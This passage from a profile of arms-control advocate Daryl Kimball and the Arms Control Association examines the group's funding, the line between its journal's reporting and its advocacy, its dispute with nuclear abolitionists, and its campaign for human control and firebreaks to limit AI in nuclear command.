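The funding behind the campaign for the deal also drew scrutiny. In May 2016 the *New York Times Magazine* published a profile of Ben Rhodes, an Obama adviser, who described how outside experts had echoed the White House's case. He named the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for work on nuclear policy. The Associated Press then reviewed the fund's grants and reported that the Arms Control Association had received $282,500. This was a large sum for the Association, whose total revenue in the year to June 2015 was $805,426.

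The Association had supported diplomacy with Iran for years, and the grant also covered work on other subjects, so it does not show that anyone bought the Association's opinion. But Ploughshares was campaigning for the deal while it funded an organisation that published news about it, and readers of that news had good reason to want to know about the funding.

### Reporting and advocacy in one journal

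Kimball publishes *Arms Control Today*, a journal that reports on governments his staff are lobbying. Its chief editor, Carol Giacomo, covered diplomacy for Reuters for more than two decades and then wrote opinion pieces for the *New York Times* editorial board, according to the Arms Control Association's *Carol Giacomo* page. Outside authors write the feature articles, and Kimball writes an editorial for each issue. The December 2026 issue has his editorial, two features, a reader's letter and nine news items.

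Kimball told Onderco that the news section is "straightforward" and that the features include a range of views. Advocacy goes into separate products, such as speeches, issue briefs and newspaper articles. He admitted that keeping them apart is hardest for him, since he might do all of these within an hour. He also thinks every good analyst does a little advocacy, because analysis leads to conclusions about policy.

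The June 2026 issue is a demanding test of this separation. Its main subject was the NPT review conference, where members assess the treaty roughly every five years. The conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. In a statement, *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Association had lobbied the delegates to obtain "tangible commitments" from the five nuclear powers. Kimball spoke to journalists at the UN on 21 May, and the Associated Press quoted him the next day. He then wrote the journal's editorial on the conference and co-wrote its news report with his colleague Libby Flatoff.

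The news report *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) is fairer than this arrangement might suggest. It quotes the conference president, Do Hung Viet, who said no single state had blocked agreement. It explains that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. It also mentions that many states wanted to express concern about Iran's breach of its inspection agreement.

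In his editorial *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball also says that no single state blocked agreement, but he names American insistence as a key reason for the failure. He does not mention Iran's refusal or its breach.

Kimball's news report is more balanced than his editorial. But the separation between the two depends on his self-discipline and Giacomo's editing, because he was campaigner, reporter and commentator at the same event. The journal's disclaimer that opinions belong to the authors and not to the Association means little when the author is the Association's executive director. The Association's June newsletter also repeats the editorial's proposal for a freeze on launchers in nearly the same words.

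The journal also publishes other views. In the same issue, five veteran diplomats offered their own explanations in *Experts Assess NPT Review Conference*. In December it printed a letter on the last three failures from Mark Goodman, a former State Department scientist. Goodman had argued in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, Iran, and he thinks these meetings should not focus on such issues.

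Kimball puts more weight on the nuclear powers' refusal to promise anything specific on disarmament. They removed a commitment to begin negotiations from the draft, leaving only a vague call for "constructive dialogue". His view is compatible with Goodman's explanation of why there was no agreed document, since Kimball is explaining why the document would have achieved little even if everyone had accepted it.

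### The argument with abolitionists

Some of Kimball's critics share his final goal. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a network of advocacy groups, built its work around the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons. Many of its supporters think that decades of small steps have let the nuclear powers postpone disarmament, and that the movement should focus on making the weapons illegal and shameful. In 2023 Ira Helfand, a leading figure in Physicians for Social Responsibility, told Onderco about a new campaign to get the United States to embrace the treaty.

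Kimball disagreed with that priority. He said Indonesia's ratification of the ban treaty would not necessarily change Russia's behaviour, bring China to negotiations or produce a successor to New START. He called the choice between practical steps and abolition "extremely unhelpful, and naive", and described his own approach as "both and". The Association works with both ICAN and supporters of deterrence. For years it privately urged the Obama and Biden administrations to stop attacking the ban treaty, and suggested that the United States might attend the treaty's meetings as an observer.

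Kimball also thinks the treaty's members played a role, though not a decisive one, in keeping Russia from using nuclear weapons. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they condemned all nuclear threats. NATO's secretary general, China, and the G20 summit in Bali then used similar language.

Kimball cites ICAN as proof that groups succeed when they unite behind one goal, yet he also asks it to take on more goals. He concedes that abolitionists have been better at explaining what nuclear weapons do to people. He said the catastrophic risk tends to come up in "paragraph eight" of his own articles and speeches.

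The disagreement is mostly about priorities, and the two camps still work together. In the first week of the NPT conference, Flatoff published a joint article with an abolitionist colleague, *Failure Not an Option* (2026). At the ban treaty's first review conference (30 November to 4 December 2026), she delivered the Association's statement, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). It described the treaty as "by itself, not an adequate response" to nuclear dangers and asked the treaty's supporters to "recalibrate" towards pressing Washington, Moscow and Beijing for concrete steps.

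Kimball made this argument in 2023, when it was easier to make. New START was still in force, and he could cite its working limit on the two largest arsenals as a result of the gradual approach. Abolitionists can now reply that his approach has not changed the nuclear powers' behavior either.

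## How artificial intelligence entered the Association's work

The Arms Control Association began publishing on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2018, and Kimball made it one of his own campaigns in 2026. He worries that AI will influence decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, even if humans always make those decisions.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. It includes people and procedures as well as radars, satellites and radios. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

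Keeping a human in the loop means that a person, not a machine, makes any decision to use nuclear weapons. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement, especially under stress. A firebreak is a technical or policy barrier that stops an AI system's output from leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. For example, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang proposed that a state could keep its early-warning system separate from the system that authorises a launch, so that a person has to carry the warning from one to the other.

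### From a series of articles to the Firebreaks project

Klare, a professor of peace studies who joined the Association as a fellow, wrote its first articles on artificial intelligence. The series, "Arms Control Tomorrow", was Kimball's idea, as Klare acknowledges in *Assessing the Dangers* (2023). It began in December 2018 with an overview of emerging military technologies. Klare covered autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks in 2019, and the automation of nuclear command in April 2020.

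In September 2019 Klare heard Shanahan praise military AI at a conference and asked whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command. Shanahan replied that this was the one area where he hesitated. Six years later Shanahan wrote about those doubts for Kimball's journal.

In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) proposed starting with research and unofficial meetings of experts, then moving to government talks, voluntary restraints and finally treaties. He used "firebreak" in its Cold War sense, to mean the barrier between conventional and nuclear war, but by 2024 he and Liang were using it to mean a barrier inside a command system.

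The Association collected Klare's articles in a report in February 2023. Its preface says that the report concentrates on the risks of these technologies because officials and the media had paid far more attention to the benefits.

*Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023) followed in May. Shannon Bugos, an analyst on Kimball's staff, drew on five online workshops of 12 to 20 participants each and found four main dangers: faster conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and new arms races. The German foreign ministry paid for the work through the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. The cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin was one of the advisers.

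In his September 2025 article, Shanahan worried more about AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems than about automated launch, which he considered well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". He feared that AI's errors could reach a president through people who did not know that AI had produced the information.

The Association is now looking for remedies through Firebreaks, a project with the European Leadership Network and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners are responding to a call for solutions from the project's funder, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page, the partners first draw up a list of specific policies, then test them for the United States through methods such as tabletop exercises, and finally ask experts on other nuclear powers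 whether the same policies would work there. The page reports no results yet.

Carnegie's money matters to the Association, which has lost several large funders. It may have contributed to the recent growth in the Association's AI work, but it cannot explain the original interest, because Klare's series began years before the project.

On 11 September 2026 the Association held an event on the same subject at the National Press Club in Washington. Kimball had asked Shanahan to revisit his article. In his speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan said AI had advanced so fast in the year since that the risks had grown. The journal's November issue carried the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature on turning human control into working safeguards.

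For most of this period Kimball published and edited other people's work. He conceived the series, suggested changes to Klare's report and reviewed Bugos's. He made his own case most fully in July 2026, crediting Klare and Liang with much of the research. Many of the risks he lists, and the firebreak between early warning and launch authority, had already appeared in their work or Shanahan's.

### Kimball's argument

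Kimball made his case in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), to an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, Italy, on 14 July 2026. He shortened the speech for his September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

He first claims that AI shortens the time for decisions and shapes what leaders believe. Until now, data have usually passed from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. AI can automate some of those steps, which removes delay but also people who might have noticed a mistake. Commanders under pressure may receive a list of responses written by an algorithm, and automation bias makes them less likely to question it.

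The software could also make errors that are hard to see. Klare and Liang point out that few real data on nuclear operations exist, so developers have to train early-warning software partly on simulations. A program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn warning signs that mean little in practice, and then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. An enemy could also tamper with the training data.

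Kimball thinks AI could make a nuclear war more likely even if the software works well. If a state can use AI to track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, the enemy may fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might then build more weapons or strike first in a crisis. Conventional and nuclear forces also share some networks, so a cyberattack meant to weaken conventional forces could look like an attack on the nuclear ones.

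Kimball also holds that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. A leader who makes the final decision can still base it on false information. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what keeping a human in the loop requires in practice.

He then argues that governments can reverse national policies. The first draft of a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI said that humans should control all actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version left this out. Kimball is right that a president could drop the American policy, but so far it has been fairly stable, even through a change of party. The Biden administration promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" presidential decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration made nearly the same promise to the NPT conference in 2026.

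From these premises he concludes that nuclear-armed states should:

- commit themselves, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons;
- build firebreaks into their command systems, keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets;
- report regularly to an international group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command, and accept independent audits;
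- move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, and agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

The ban on AI in nuclear targeting is in the speech but not in the editorial, and the call for audits is only in the editorial.

### A president and a short menu

Suppose early-warning sensors report missiles heading for the United States. An AI system reads the data, estimates what the enemy is trying to do and drafts three options for a nuclear strike in response, but does not include the option of waiting. An officer reads the three options to the president, who has ten minutes to decide and picks the second. Officers check that the order is genuine and send it to the missile crews.

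This satisfies Kimball's first rule, at least formally, because a person made the decision. It also satisfies the basic firebreak, because nothing could launch without human approval. AI remains physically separate from launch authority, provided the system has no connection to the equipment that sends the order. If the attack really is nuclear, the reply is consistent with using the weapons only to deter nuclear attack.

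The menu breaks the rule against using AI in targeting, because software chose what to strike. The ten-minute deadline conflicts with the call to move away from prompt retaliation. Whether the government met the reporting rule depends on what it told other states about the software before the crisis. An audit might have found that the system never offered waiting as an option, but only if the auditors had tested it with similar warnings.

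The September editorial alone might allow the menu. It does not explicitly ban AI in targeting, so the case against the menu depends on the word "effective" in the phrase "effective human control". Kimball's rules would be easier to apply if he said how much time, information or choice a president needs for control to be effective.

Human planners prepare strike options in advance, so presidents would face a short list even without AI. Kimball fears that algorithms will leave out creative alternatives, but he offers no evidence that lists written by people are better. Accountability is a stronger argument for his targeting rule than the quality of the options, because a president can ask a planner why an option is missing but may get no useful answer about a program whose workings nobody fully understands.

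### The case for AI in nuclear command

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, says AI provides "decision advantage". Its commander argued in October 2024 that AI and data analysis also strengthen deterrence. His successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI had become integral to the command's mission because it helps staff interpret huge amounts of data.

This argument challenges Kimball's first premise, because faster analysis need not mean a faster decision. If software can assess a warning in one minute instead of five, the president has four more minutes to think. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, help monitor arms control agreements and make warheads safer. But he wants leaders to demand a thorough examination of AI across nuclear command and the systems around it, because errors can spread from one system to another. He thinks guardrails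 or outright bans may be necessary where the cumulative effects are too dangerous. He also expects that greatly speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing the human role would do more harm than good.

Kimball does not weigh these benefits in either text. He mentions the appeal of speed only as something that may weaken human oversight. He argues more convincingly that leaders can gain far more time by giving up prompt retaliation than by buying faster software. But this conflicts with his warning about submarines and mobile missiles. If AI makes those weapons easier to find, states will be more afraid of losing them and less willing to wait. Klare and Liang expected that such a state might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

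Another objection is that the promise Kimball wants is unnecessary because no government intends to let a machine make launch decisions. In 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or its formal decision procedures. Kimball has a good answer, since his argument concerns the information and options that reach a leader, and Strategic Command already uses AI to interpret data. But his evidence does not fully support his claim that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to put AI into nuclear command. The only military officials he quotes are American, and their statements do not show that AI has entered the command system itself.

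Verification is the hardest problem for Kimball. Inspectors can count missiles, and the zero-yield rule on nuclear testing sets a clear limit that seismic stations can help monitor. But a ban on AI in targeting would need a definition that separates AI from older planning software, and the military has used some forms of AI since the 1960s. Satellite images cannot show what a program does, and its owner can change it after an inspection.

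Klare recognised in 2020 that AI is harder to count and monitor than missiles. He cited the physicist James Acton's idea that states could enforce a promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, because the victim could detect an intrusion and retaliate. This method would not work for limits on AI in a state's own command system, since other states would have no intrusion to detect.

Kimball's reporting rule and audits are a partial answer. Other governments could question the reports, and a false report could embarrass the government that filed it. But he does not say who would do the audits, or why a state would let outsiders examine some of its most secret systems. A physical gap between early warning and launch authority would be easier to inspect than software, though inspectors would still need access. Until someone solves these problems, his firebreaks are more realistic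 as precautions that each state takes for its own safety than as terms of a treaty.

### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they called for caution in developing military AI. The statement was not binding and did not explain what human control requires. Four days earlier, Klare and Liang had published their argument that such language was inadequate.

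On 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Kimball based his reporting proposal partly on this resolution. But the resolution is not binding on states, and it relies on national policies, which he considers too easy to change.

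All five NPT nuclear powers have now endorsed human control in some form. Britain, France and the United States did so in a 2022 paper that did not mention AI. Russia told the NPT conference in May 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

In his September 2026 editorial, Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use their Washington summit that month to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both steps could help in a crisis, but neither sets rules for nuclear command. In his October editorial, the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026), Kimball called the summit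 "another missed opportunity" and proposed that the five powers negotiate a binding declaration on human control.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that a human must be involved before any major military operation starts, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more kinds of military action than the Biden-Xi statement, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

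Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kimball called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", because the five NPT nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

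The new dialogue could still give Kimball an opening. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
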